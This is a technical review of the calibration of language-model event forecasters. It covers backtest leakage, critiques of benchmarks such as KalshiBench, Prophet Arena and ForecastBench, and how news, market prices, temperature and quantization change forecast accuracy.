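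Suppose the balance is +3 at 60% and −1 at 70%. The forecaster picks 60% with probability 1/4 and 70% with probability 3/4, so that each balance multiplied by its probability has the same size. If the event occurs, the balance at 60% gets worse or the balance at 70% gets better, depending on the draw, and if it doesn't occur the reverse happens. To see the average effect, multiply each balance by its probability and by the change it would undergo:

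Event occurs: (1/4)(3)(0.4) + (3/4)(−1)(0.3) = 0.075

Event does not occur: (1/4)(3)(−0.6) + (3/4)(−1)(−0.7) = 0.075

The two results are equal, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one outcome over the other. The remaining error is proportional to the 10-point gap between neighbouring values, and the forecaster can make it as small as they like by using a finer scale. Over a long enough sequence, the average miscalibration shrinks towards a limit set by that gap.

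This forecaster uses only its own past forecasts and their outcomes, so it would behave identically if the questions were about football or interest rates. Its success means that a low ECE over a long record does not prove any knowledge of the events, and a developer who trained or selected an oracle for calibration alone could end up with one that also lacks this knowledge. A good Brier score is harder to get this way because the score also rewards discrimination. For an event with a true probability of 70%, Roitman (2026) shows in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* that a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while forecasts of 50% and 90% both have 0.25.

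The theorem requires no assumptions about how outcomes arise, so it holds under all three kinds of shift, including the relation shift that no check on inputs can detect. Methods that recalibrate an oracle as outcomes arrive draw on the same idea, and some methods for setting price intervals have a similar long-run guarantee.

But the guarantee covers only the average over a long sequence, and the method needs each outcome before it can adjust. When contracts take months to resolve, its record of past errors is out of date. Its forecasts could also be 20 points too high throughout a two-month crash, offset by forecasts that are too low in calmer months. The method also doesn't separate topics unless the forecaster tracks errors separately for each one, so events forecast at 80% could keep happening 90% of the time in sport and 60% in crypto.

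## Benchmarks on events after the training cutoff

Most experiments on how training affects calibration use questions with settled answers, which a model may have memorized. To test models as event forecasters, researchers use questions whose outcomes became known only after the training cutoff of every model compared. They score each model's predicted probabilities against the outcomes.

In a live test, models answer questions that are still open, and researchers wait for the outcomes. This is hard to cheat but can take months. A backtest is quicker because it uses questions that have already resolved, and it tries to limit the model to what people could have known on an earlier date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines why that limit often fails and why a good benchmark score may not carry over to real forecasting.

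### How answers leak into a backtest

Backtests often let the model search the web but hide pages dated after the forecast. This filter can miss later information because publishers update pages without changing the date. A preview of a football match, for example, can become a report of the result under its original date. Old pages also carry sidebars and links with current headlines.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page directly gave the answer. DuckDuckGo did worse on 389 questions, with major leaks for 81% and direct answers for 55%. Forecasts made from leak-free pages had a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than always forecasting 50%, while forecasts made from pages with strong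 leaks scored 0.10.

Newer search tools also leak outcomes. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) avoided this by saving what four commercial search services returned while prediction-market questions were still open, and giving models those saved results later. When they repeated the searches after the questions had resolved, the new results all but stated the outcome for up to 92% of the questions, despite date filters.

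Leaked results distort measured calibration as well as accuracy. Access to the result makes a model both confident and correct, so its high confidence looks justified in a backtest. A recalibration map fitted to that backtest would not lower the confidence, and the model would then be overconfident on live questions.

A present-day search engine can leak information about later events through its choice of pages, even when the pages really are old. Checking each page for later information won't catch this. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and asked for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

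Small leaks matter when the claimed advantage is small. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a backtest in which a system scored 0.108 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) scored 0.111. The system's developers acknowledged leaks in 1.65% of its search results. If a leak improves the score on a question by 0.14, as in the Google experiment, leaks on about 2% of the questions would account for the whole 0.003 difference.

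A model's training data can also extend past its stated cutoff. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about when President Biden met President Xi that November. It gave the correct date when Paleka and colleagues wrote in the system prompt that its cutoff was November. They can't rule out a lucky guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. The safest option they suggest is to use only events after a model's release date, because its weights rarely change after that.

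The choice of questions can give answers away too. Suppose a 2025 backtest includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can have a known answer in 2025 only if the answer is no. Conversely, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve in 2023 only if the answer is yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for similar reasons. Such questions help a model that knows it is in a backtest. They also change the base rate, so a correction fitted to them may be wrong for open questions.

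Some researchers write questions from news reports after the event, which creates a different bias because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. On yes-or-no questions from the same dataset, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time by using shortcuts in the text.

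### Why a few hundred questions may not be enough

Live tests avoid most of these leaks, but they usually cover a short period and include only questions that resolve quickly, so many questions can depend on the same event.

Suppose fifty questions will all resolve yes if one candidate wins an election and no if the other does, and each candidate has a 50% chance. A forecaster who says 50% every time is right about the odds, but has a Brier score of 0.25 and an ECE of 0.50, because either all fifty events happen or none do. A forecaster who says 95% every time has a Brier score of 0.0025 and an ECE of 0.05 if the first candidate wins. The second forecaster's expected Brier score is much worse, at about 0.45. But if ten models each bet on a random candidate this way, about five will look almost perfect, and one of them will rank first. Paleka and colleagues warn that the winner of a forecasting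 benchmark may therefore have won because it was overconfident. They recommend testing over several separate periods, so that no single event decides the ranking.

A more useful forecaster can also look worse calibrated. In another of their examples, one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% has an ECE of zero. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. One of the five wins, so the 10% forecasts come true 20% of the time and the ECE rises to about 0.01, but the Brier score improves from 0.0099 to 0.0085. The ECE is worse largely because there is only one conclave. Over many conclaves, front-runners who each had a 10% chance would win about 10% of the time.

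Errors in a benchmark's recorded outcomes matter most when forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. Polymarket has resolved some contracts incorrectly, and one automated method for settling benchmark questions got 1% to 5% of them wrong. If 3% of the recorded outcomes are wrong, events that truly have a 99% chance will be recorded as happening about 96% of the time, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster will look overconfident.

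### KalshiBench

Nel built KalshiBench from contracts on Kalshi and gave five models a sample of 300 questions, each with its resolution criteria but no news or prices. The published expected calibration error (ECE) ranges from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. Nel concludes that all five models are overconfident, that only Claude beats always forecasting the base rate, and that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

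GPT-5.2's figure is suspect because the model seems to have reported its confidence in its chosen answer, while the scoring expected the probability of yes. Readers can also check the other models for the same problem using the paper's tables. A model that answers "no" should give yes a probability below 50%, so the number of "no" answers should roughly equal the number of stated probabilities below 50%.

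| Model | "No" answers | Stated probabilities below 50% | Published ECE | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

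Only Claude's two counts are close. GPT-5.2 apparently gave its confidence in its answer almost every time, while DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen switched between the two readings. At least 162 of DeepSeek's "no" answers came with a number of 50% or more, as did at least 141 of Kimi's and 111 of Qwen's.

GPT-5.2's ECE confirms the problem. The model's stated number was higher than the reported accuracy in every bin, so its ECE is the mean stated number minus the share of yes outcomes, 0.798 − 0.403 = 0.395. The "accuracy" column contains the frequency of yes for the other models too. That is the right comparison for a model that states the probability of yes, so Claude's ECE of 0.120 is roughly sound. The other four ECEs don't measure calibration, because they compare the frequency of yes with a number that isn't the probability of yes.

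The last column of the table gives a better idea of how overconfident each model was. It takes mean confidence in whichever answer the stated number favours and subtracts the share of answers that were right. (This is a minimum for the confidence version of ECE, because overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another.)

The claim of overconfidence holds for four of the models, with gaps of 9 to 16 points, but Claude's gap of 4.5 points is within the margin of error of about 5 points for 300 questions. Some of Claude's ECE could also be due to chance, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same spread of forecasts would typically have an ECE of about 0.06. High confidence was still a poor guide to accuracy for every model. Among answers with more than 90% confidence, 15% of DeepSeek's were wrong, 21% of Claude's, 28% of GPT-5.2's, 31% of Kimi's and 32% of Qwen's.

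The published Brier scores don't support the claim that only Claude beat the base rate, because they treat a confident "no" as a confident "yes", which heavily penalises correct answers. The paper's averages allow a rough recalculation with the stated numbers read as in the last column. GPT-5.2's score then falls from 0.433 to about 0.25, Qwen's from 0.346 to 0.26, Kimi's from 0.347 to a little under 0.24, and DeepSeek's from 0.339 to 0.22, while Claude's changes only from 0.227 to 0.22. A constant forecast at the base rate scores 0.24, and each model's score has a standard error of about 0.015. All five models therefore scored close to the base rate, and the test can't show which of them really beat it.

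The evidence that reasoning harms calibration is also weak, because it rests mainly on GPT-5.2's ECE, which is largely an artefact. The three models that Nel classes as reasoning models do have larger gaps (12 to 16 points) than Claude and DeepSeek. But they come from different companies and differ in many other ways, and Nel didn't run any model both with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning may make calibration worse, as the theory of next-token training also suggests, but this experiment can't separate its effect from those of the other differences between the models.

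KalshiBench is also limited by its short test period, since all 300 questions closed within a 46-day period in October and November 2025. Two of the models had a training cutoff listed only as October 2025, which the paper treats as 1 October, so their training data could include some of the answers. Most topics have too few questions to give useful results. Claude was right on 4 of 11 crypto questions and wrong on the only science question, and the paper suggests that calibration is worse in such fields. If Claude's true accuracy on crypto were the same as its overall accuracy, it would do this badly on 11 questions about one time in 40. With 13 topics, a result this poor in one of them is less surprising.

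### Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena, by Yang and colleagues, is a live benchmark that adds 20 events a day. Each event can have many contracts, such as one for each team that might win a championship. The published results cover 72,136 contracts on the 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. Along with the prices, the models received news collected by a search agent based on GPT-4o. The table gives results for the five models that the paper discusses most.

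| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Average return on $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.943 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.805 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.899 |

All five models were better calibrated than the market price, but only GPT-5 had a better Brier score, and its lead of 0.003 was within the margin of error of 0.006. Llama 4 Scout had a lower ECE than the market but a much worse Brier score, which suggests weaker discrimination.

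No model made money. GPT-5's return has a 95% confidence interval of about $0.90 to $0.985, which excludes breaking even. This overlaps with the interval for betting on the market's own probabilities, about $0.86 to $0.94, so GPT-5's higher return may be due to chance. The betting rule is rather harsh because it stakes a dollar on every contract, even when the model barely disagrees with the price. A trader who bet only on large disagreements might do better or worse, depending on whether the model is right when it disagrees, which an average ECE doesn't measure.

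These ECEs are far lower than any in KalshiBench, although both benchmarks use Kalshi contracts. Prophet Arena gave models news and prices, and a model that stays near a reasonable price will usually be fairly well calibrated. Its larger sample also reduces the part of ECE due to chance. Many of the forecasts in Prophet Arena are near 0% or 100%, where the best-calibrated model, OpenAI's o3, was almost always right. The two benchmarks therefore don't contradict each other, but an operator whose oracle works without prices shouldn't expect an ECE of 0.04.

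There is less independent evidence than the number of contracts suggests. Each event has 53 contracts on average, and their outcomes are often linked. For example, only one team can win a championship. Sport makes up 76% of the events and politics only 7%. Yang and colleagues report that the main patterns hold when they give the categories more equal weight.

The results also leave out the last three hours before resolution. By then the models had lost their early lead over the market, because traders reacted faster to breaking news. Yang and colleagues excluded these forecasts because they wanted to test reasoning, and forecasts made that late depend mostly on having the newest information. That is reasonable for comparing models, but an oracle that quotes prices until a contract closes must also work in those hours. If it keeps quoting 70% after traders have learned that the event won't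 happen, they can sell it contracts at 70 cents until it updates.

### Differences between topics

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) measured how much forecasting ability depends on the subject. They collected about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, dating from January to July 2025. Many were useless as tests, such as whether a particular user would be active on Manifold by April. They removed thinly traded markets and used a language model to sort and filter the rest, which left 392 questions. They tested four models on 150 of these, 25 in each of six topics. In the main test the models saw only the question and its creation date, and in a separate test they also received news.

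Without news, GPT-5 was right on 84% of geopolitical questions, 68% of technology questions, 64% of political ones, 56% of financial ones, and 52% of questions about sport and entertainment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did best on geopolitics, at 84%, and worst on finance, at 44%. Each topic had 25 questions, so the margin of error on each figure is 14 to 20 points. Geopolitics was probably easier than sport for these models, but the order of the topics between them could easily be due to chance.

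By contrast, Li and colleagues had earlier found geopolitical questions on Polymarket much harder than weather questions for Claude Opus 4.6. Both samples of geopolitical questions are small, and the category ranges from routine diplomacy to the timing of a ceasefire. An operator can't judge how hard questions will be from their topic alone.

The calibration results are even less certain. GPT-5's ECE ranged from 0.09 on geopolitics to 0.26 on sport. On 25 questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would often have an ECE of 0.15 to 0.2 by chance, so chance could explain most of this range.

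Some of the figures also appear to have the same fault as KalshiBench's. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitical questions but had a Brier score of 0.40, which is impossible if it always gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 50%. A right answer would then have a squared error of at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1, so the score could not exceed 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The prompt asked for an answer and a "confidence" between 0 and 1 but didn't specify which outcome the confidence referred to. In the paper's examples, one "no" answer has a confidence of 0.34, apparently the probability of yes, and another has 0.85, apparently the probability of no. This doesn't affect the accuracy figures, but GPT-4.1's ECEs, which reach 0.49, are unreliable.

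### Comparisons with market prices

*Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets* (Halldórsson, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared six models' forecasts with Polymarket prices on 53 markets between late July and mid-September 2025, every day while the markets were open. Each model received summaries of recent news. The final dataset has 14,099 forecasts, each paired with that day's price.

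Market prices were more accurate than every model at every stage of a market's life. The best model, DeepSeek R1, had a median Brier score 0.030 worse than the market's, and the worst, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was 0.122 worse. Averaging the six models gave a gap of 0.072, larger than DeepSeek R1's. The models were all given the same news, which may be why their errors didn't cancel.

The gap was much smaller in thinly traded markets, where the median difference was between 0.003 and 0.005, compared with more than 0.07 in most comparisons for busier markets. This might mean that a language model is most useful where few people trade and the price contains less information. The thinly traded questions could also have been easier, since both the model and the market score close to zero when an answer is nearly certain. Each group had only 17 or 18 markets, which is too few to tell which explanation is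 right, even with thousands of daily forecasts on the same events.

Halldórsson also fitted a regression that combined the six forecasts with the price, and used it to trade. It earned an average of 9.8 cents per trade on the markets used to fit it, but only 0.7 cents on markets left out of the fitting. Buying the market's favourite earned almost four times as much in total. The large drop in profit suggests that the regression mostly fitted chance patterns in its sample, which is a risk for any correction with several adjustable weights and only about fifty events to fit them on.

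The models in the thesis were old or small even when it was written, but a newer test had a similar result. Tao and colleagues opened their first batch of 150 questions, taken from Polymarket and Kalshi, on 14 September 2026. Each question had to close within 14 days and start with a price between 10% and 90%, which removed the easiest ones. The researchers saved new search results every two days for two weeks, and models then forecast from the saved results without seeing the price. The opening prices had a Brier score of 0.215 on the 144 questions with usable outcomes. All the models, including Google's recent Gemini 3.8 Flash, were less accurate than the market.

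None of these results show that market prices are better calibrated than language models. The thesis and the main results of ForecastGym concern Brier scores. Prophet Arena found the market price more accurate than most of its five main models but worse calibrated than all five.

### ForecastBench and the missing calibration figures

ForecastBench, a live benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the best-known comparison between language models and expert human forecasters. According to Epoch AI, its questions are either market questions, taken from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, or dataset questions, which are generated automatically from databases and ask, for example, whether a share price will rise. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count of 6,402 questions in which half came from a single database of armed conflicts, so an overall score may be a poor guide to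 performance on other topics.

Accuracy on ForecastBench has improved quickly. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 was the best model, with a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, a later update, reported a gap of 0.017 and predicted that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a wide margin of error.

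AI systems may have matched superforecasters earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. It searches for news, combines forecasts from several models and uses another model to review their reasoning.

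The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it compares scores on different questions by adjusting for their difficulty. It acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, makes the same objection more forcefully. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the objection is correct. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* also points out that early rankings can reverse. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters' median on the preliminary table in March 2026, but only one was still above it in April.

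Results also differ between sites. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, in May 2026 the best ordinary models performed nearly as well as the combined forecast of Metaculus users but still much worse than the site's professional forecasters. That comparison left out systems built specially for forecasting, such as Cassi's.

A more basic problem is that forecasters on ForecastBench can see the market price. Paleka and colleagues had warned that a system could match human forecasters by copying them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, tested whether any forecaster had done better than copying the price. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by 11 August 2026, 442 had scored worse than the price they received. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found no forecaster that had beaten it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters'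 median came close. A system that copies the price also copies its calibration, so even a very low ECE on these questions might be due to the market.

The reported gains in accuracy don't show whether calibration has improved. On ForecastBench the Brier score of the best models fell by 0.015 in a year, from 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20. Because the score squares each error, removing a uniform calibration error of about 12 percentage points would produce the same fall (0.12² ≈ 0.014) without any better discrimination. Better discrimination could also explain the whole fall, even if calibration stayed the same or got slightly worse. The difference matters to anyone choosing an oracle, because if the gain came from calibration, recalibrating the older model could have achieved much of it, whereas recalibration can't improve discrimination. The institute could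 separate the two with Murphy's decomposition, but its announcements give only overall scores and rankings.

We found no calibration figures for models released in the second half of 2026, although some may exist. Prophet Arena's published ECEs cover events up to October 2025, and the models in KalshiBench date from 2025. An operator who adopts a newer model will therefore have to measure its calibration on new questions, using the same prompt and information sources as the oracle.

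## Experiments that change the model's evidence or settings

An oracle's calibration can change when its operator adds a news feed, shows it a market price or runs the same model more cheaply. It is better to test these effects by asking the same model the same questions twice and changing only one condition, because a comparison of different models can't isolate them, just as KalshiBench couldn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

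When an experiment changes the model's evidence, the questions must stay the same. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a small forecasting model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the news in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and on 26% to 33% when it did not. But the two groups contain different questions, and an outcome that newspapers already discuss may be easier to predict even without the articles. Asking every question both with and without the articles removes this problem. It also keeps the base rate fixed, so any change in the Brier score must come from calibration or discrimination.

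Forecasts can vary randomly between runs. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter forecaster twice, changing only the random seed. Its forecasts differed by 6 percentage points on average, and 12% crossed the 50% line. If a single forecast crosses 50% after a change to the model's evidence or settings, that is therefore only weak evidence that the change caused it.

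### News in the prompt

Karkar and Chopra asked four models the same 150 questions again, this time with up to ten news snippets per question. They searched for articles published before the question's creation date and removed any later ones they noticed. The table covers GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose scores show no clear sign of the mix-up between confidence and probability that affects GPT-4.1. Each cell shows the result without news, then with it.

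| Topic | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 Brier | GPT-5 ECE | Claude accuracy | Claude Brier | Claude ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 52% → 56% | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.20 → 0.25 | 68% → 56% | 0.23 → 0.27 | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Finance | 56% → 60% | 0.26 → 0.23 | 0.20 → 0.14 | 44% → 56% | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.30 |
| Geopolitics | 84% → 84% | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.09 → 0.16 | 84% → 80% | 0.12 → 0.15 | 0.12 → 0.21 |
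| Politics | 64% → 72% | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.17 → 0.12 | 68% → 64% | 0.22 → 0.26 | 0.25 → 0.26 |
| Sport | 52% → 56% | 0.28 → 0.23 | 0.26 → 0.25 | 48% → 60% | 0.28 → 0.22 | 0.33 → 0.19 |
| Technology | 68% → 68% | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.23 → 0.30 | 68% → 52% | 0.25 → 0.29 | 0.27 → 0.36 |

News made almost no difference to overall accuracy. The four models together gave 382 correct answers out of 600 without it and 373 with it. With news, average accuracy rose from 47% to 59% on finance and from 52% to 59% on sport, but fell from 68% to 58% on technology and from 63% to 49% on entertainment.

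With only 25 questions per topic, these differences are uncertain. GPT-5's number of correct answers never changed by more than two, and most of the changes in ECE are small enough to be due to chance. All four models also received the same snippets, so a few misleading articles could explain the fall on entertainment questions.

Karkar and Chopra also read the models' reasoning and describe three ways in which news made forecasts worse. One was giving recent reports too much weight. On 11 June 2025 a model was asked for the probability that the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 two days later. Without news it didn't have the index's current level and gave 34%. It raised its forecast to 54% when given news that the index had just returned to about 6,000 and that Barclays had raised its year-end target to 6,050. The index fell short. A year-end target is hardly relevant to a two-day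 forecast. If daily moves have a standard deviation of 1%, the probability of rising more than about 0.8% in two days is roughly 28%, so the news of the current level should have lowered the forecast slightly.

The second failure is anchoring on rumours. The example question is whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. According to the paper's main text, headlines calling a rise to 150% "likely" changed a model's answer from no to yes. But in the full reasoning in the appendix, the model still answers no after reading the news, although its probability of yes rises from 12% to 42%. Some of that rise was reasonable, because the news also reported that tariffs had already reached as much as 145%. The main text also dates the headlines to late April and May, after the model's supposed forecast date of 11 April. The example is therefore poor evidence of anchoring on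 rumours, though the problem may still exist.

The third failure, a drift in the meaning of a term, has a clearer example. A question asked whether "MATS applications" would open in March. Without news, the model took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications then, and gave a 58% probability. The search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which opens registration months before its March event, and the forecast fell to 35%. The correct answer was yes. A recalibration map can't fix this kind of error because the forecast is for the wrong event. The prompt contained only the question and its creation date, so including the contract's full rules might have prevented the mistake.

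A newer and larger experiment in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gives a better idea than three chosen examples of how often news misleads a model. It tested eight recent models on 287 questions, all posed as of 1 July 2026. The models forecast in four settings: without tools, with an archive of earlier news, with web search screened to exclude later information, and with both sources. When they had tools, they chose their own searches and could open whole articles.

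All eight models had better Brier scores with each kind of retrieval. With both sources, GPT-6 Astra improved from about 0.209 to 0.173 and Kimi K3 from 0.236 to 0.183. Leaks can't explain most of the gain, because the archive, which contained only pages saved before the forecast date, produced about four fifths of it. Averaged over the models, 41 questions went from worse than a permanent 50% forecast to better, while 11 went the other way. Another 76 stayed worse with or without retrieval. (Some of the questions had been written with their outcomes visible, which could have affected which ones entered the set.)

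Retrieval also lowered ECE for seven of the eight models. The exception was Qwen3.6-35B, whose ECE rose from 0.125 to 0.139 even though its Brier score improved. With both sources, GPT-6 Astra had an ECE of 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.110. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance on a sample this size, so Astra's result is not evidence of miscalibration, but Claude's probably is.

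Wang and colleagues found failures similar to the earlier ones. Several models gave more weight to an unofficial launch date from social media than to a newer official statement, and some applied one coin's production schedule to another. But topic had a different effect in this experiment. Retrieval helped on technology questions, and 7 of the 11 questions on which it misled the models were about finance. Neither study is enough reason for an operator to turn news on or off by topic.

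The amount of research may matter more. Models that read more pages gained more from retrieval (rank correlation 0.83), but eight models are too few to rule out other explanations. In an earlier run with different questions and a lower limit on searches, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did slightly worse with retrieval than without it.

News can also worsen calibration while improving discrimination. Lu and Zhang tested this with two small models on 500 ForecastBench questions, of which 15% resolved yes.

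| Forecaster | Mean forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, no news | 33% | 0.183 | 0.159 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 7B, news | 49% | 0.343 | 0.250 | 0.722 |
| Qwen 7B, news, cautious prompt, fewer articles | 39% | 0.242 | 0.184 | 0.744 |
| Hermes 8B, no news | 42% | 0.270 | 0.192 | 0.719 |
| Hermes 8B, news | 48% | 0.325 | 0.226 | 0.750 |

In every row the ECE is almost exactly the mean forecast minus 15%, so nearly all the miscalibration comes from overestimating the chance of yes. News made the overestimation worse, though it slightly improved the models' ability to separate events that happened from those that didn't. When Lu and Zhang added five deliberately balanced articles to each question, the average forecast rose by another 3 to 7 points. The models seem to have treated coverage of a possible event as evidence that it would happen.

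A recalibration map could remove much of this bias, but the right correction depends on how many articles the model receives. Qwen's average forecast was 20% when no article passed its relevance filter and 46% when three to five did. A map fitted on well-covered questions would therefore lower forecasts too much on questions with little coverage, and on any question asked while the search tool was down.

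Models can also react too little to news. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) gave small open models one dated news item at a time, over 1,613 pairs of questions and news items. The models' forecasts changed much less than the Metaculus community's did. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the human forecasters could read everything published in the meantime and the model saw only one item. The result is compatible with Lu and Zhang's, because a model may raise its forecast too much when a topic has a lot of coverage and still give too little weight to an individual report that matters.

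### The market price in the prompt

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, tested ways of giving GPT-5.1 a market price as evidence. They used Kalshi's "mention markets", where a contract pays if a company says a particular word during its next earnings call. The model forecast 856 contracts a week before each call, using up to 100 news items, the transcript of the company's previous call, or both.

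In one version, the price was just another item in the prompt. In another, which the paper calls market-conditioned prompting, the prompt instructed the model to start from the price, judge whether the evidence showed it was too high, too low or fair, and then give a revised probability. For example, if a contract on "tariff" costs 58 cents, the model should start at 58% and move away from it only if the last call and the recent news justify doing so.

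| What GPT-5.1 received | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.264 | 0.199 |
| News | 0.237 | 0.139 |
| Previous transcript | 0.204 | 0.111 |
| News and transcript | 0.199 | 0.093 |
| News, transcript and listed price | 0.167 | 0.071 |
| News, transcript and market-conditioned prompt | 0.147 | 0.051 |
| *Market price alone, no model* | *0.140* | *0.065* |

The market's own accuracy can account for the whole improvement in the Brier score. Market-conditioned prompting lowered the score by 0.052 compared with prompting with news and transcript, but copying the market price would have lowered it by 0.059. On average, the model's revisions to the price made the forecast slightly less accurate.

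Copying the market price would have lowered ECE by 0.028, about two thirds of the 0.041 improvement. The remaining 0.014 might be a real benefit of the model's revisions. But it could also be chance, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.03 on 856 contracts, and contracts on the same call aren't independent. Since the Brier score got worse while ECE improved, the revisions probably reduced discrimination relative to the market price.

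Kim and colleagues argue that the better results come from making the model reason about the price, because both prompts contained the same price. However, the market-conditioned prompt also included a statement that the market is often right and an instruction to lean towards the price when uncertain. The model might have done better only because it copied the price more closely. Testing a third prompt that instructed the model to defer to the price without analysing it would separate the two explanations.

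The revisions looked most useful when the market itself was uncertain. The model and the market fell on opposite sides of 50% for 70 contracts, and the market was closer to the outcome on 42 of them. At prices between 50 and 70 cents, the model was closer on 22 of 38, but a fair coin would do at least that well about one time in five. Above 70 cents, the model was closer on only 1 of 14. (Blending the market-conditioned forecast with the price gave a Brier score of 0.139, barely better than the price alone.)

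A stronger system may improve more on the market price. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.075 on market questions for a system that searched for evidence and was given the price, compared with 0.096 for the price alone. ForecastBench's best model at the time scored 0.109 even with the price in its prompt, which is worse than if it had copied the price.

An oracle that relies on the market price for its calibration may be less well calibrated without it. In the mention markets, removing the listed price raised GPT-5.1's ECE from 0.071 to 0.093 and its Brier score from 0.167 to 0.199. A wrong price from a thin or manipulated market could be worse than no price, because a model instructed to rely on it would repeat the error. Operators should therefore test the oracle with the price removed, even if it normally has one.

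### Quantization, temperature and model versions

A provider can change how a model runs without changing the questions, the evidence or the training. Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but slightly alters its calculations. Temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most likely next token. When an oracle reads its probability from the tokens "yes" and "no", the effect of temperature T is exact:

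log-odds(p at temperature T) = log-odds(p at temperature 1) / T

A probability of 70% at temperature 1 becomes about 85% at temperature 0.5 and 60% at temperature 2. The model has the same information in all three cases, but at most one of these probabilities can be calibrated.

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured how such changes affect conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a threshold for which answers to keep. Their method listed possible answers to each question, with the threshold chosen so that 90% of the lists would contain the right one. They tested eight small models under twelve settings, combining three levels of quantization with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2.

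Suppose the threshold keeps every answer with a probability of at least 10%. If a model gives a wrong answer 75% and the right one 25% at temperature 2, the threshold keeps both. Lowering the temperature to 0.5, a quarter of its original value, raises the odds to the fourth power, so the odds favoring the wrong answer go from 3:1 to 81:1. The right answer now has a probability of about 1% and falls below the threshold.

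The table gives average coverage when the models ran with 4-bit quantization at temperature 0.5. The first column uses a threshold fitted under those settings, and the others use thresholds fitted under the remaining eleven.

| Questions | Same settings | Average of the other eleven | Worst of the other eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple choice) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
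| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by subject) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

On MMLU-Pro, a list meant to miss the right answer 10% of the time missed it 36% of the time on average and 49% in the worst case. The loss of coverage varied considerably across datasets and models. Average coverage on a fourth dataset, MobileActions, changed by only a few percentage points, and some models stayed above the 90% target on DBpedia-14.

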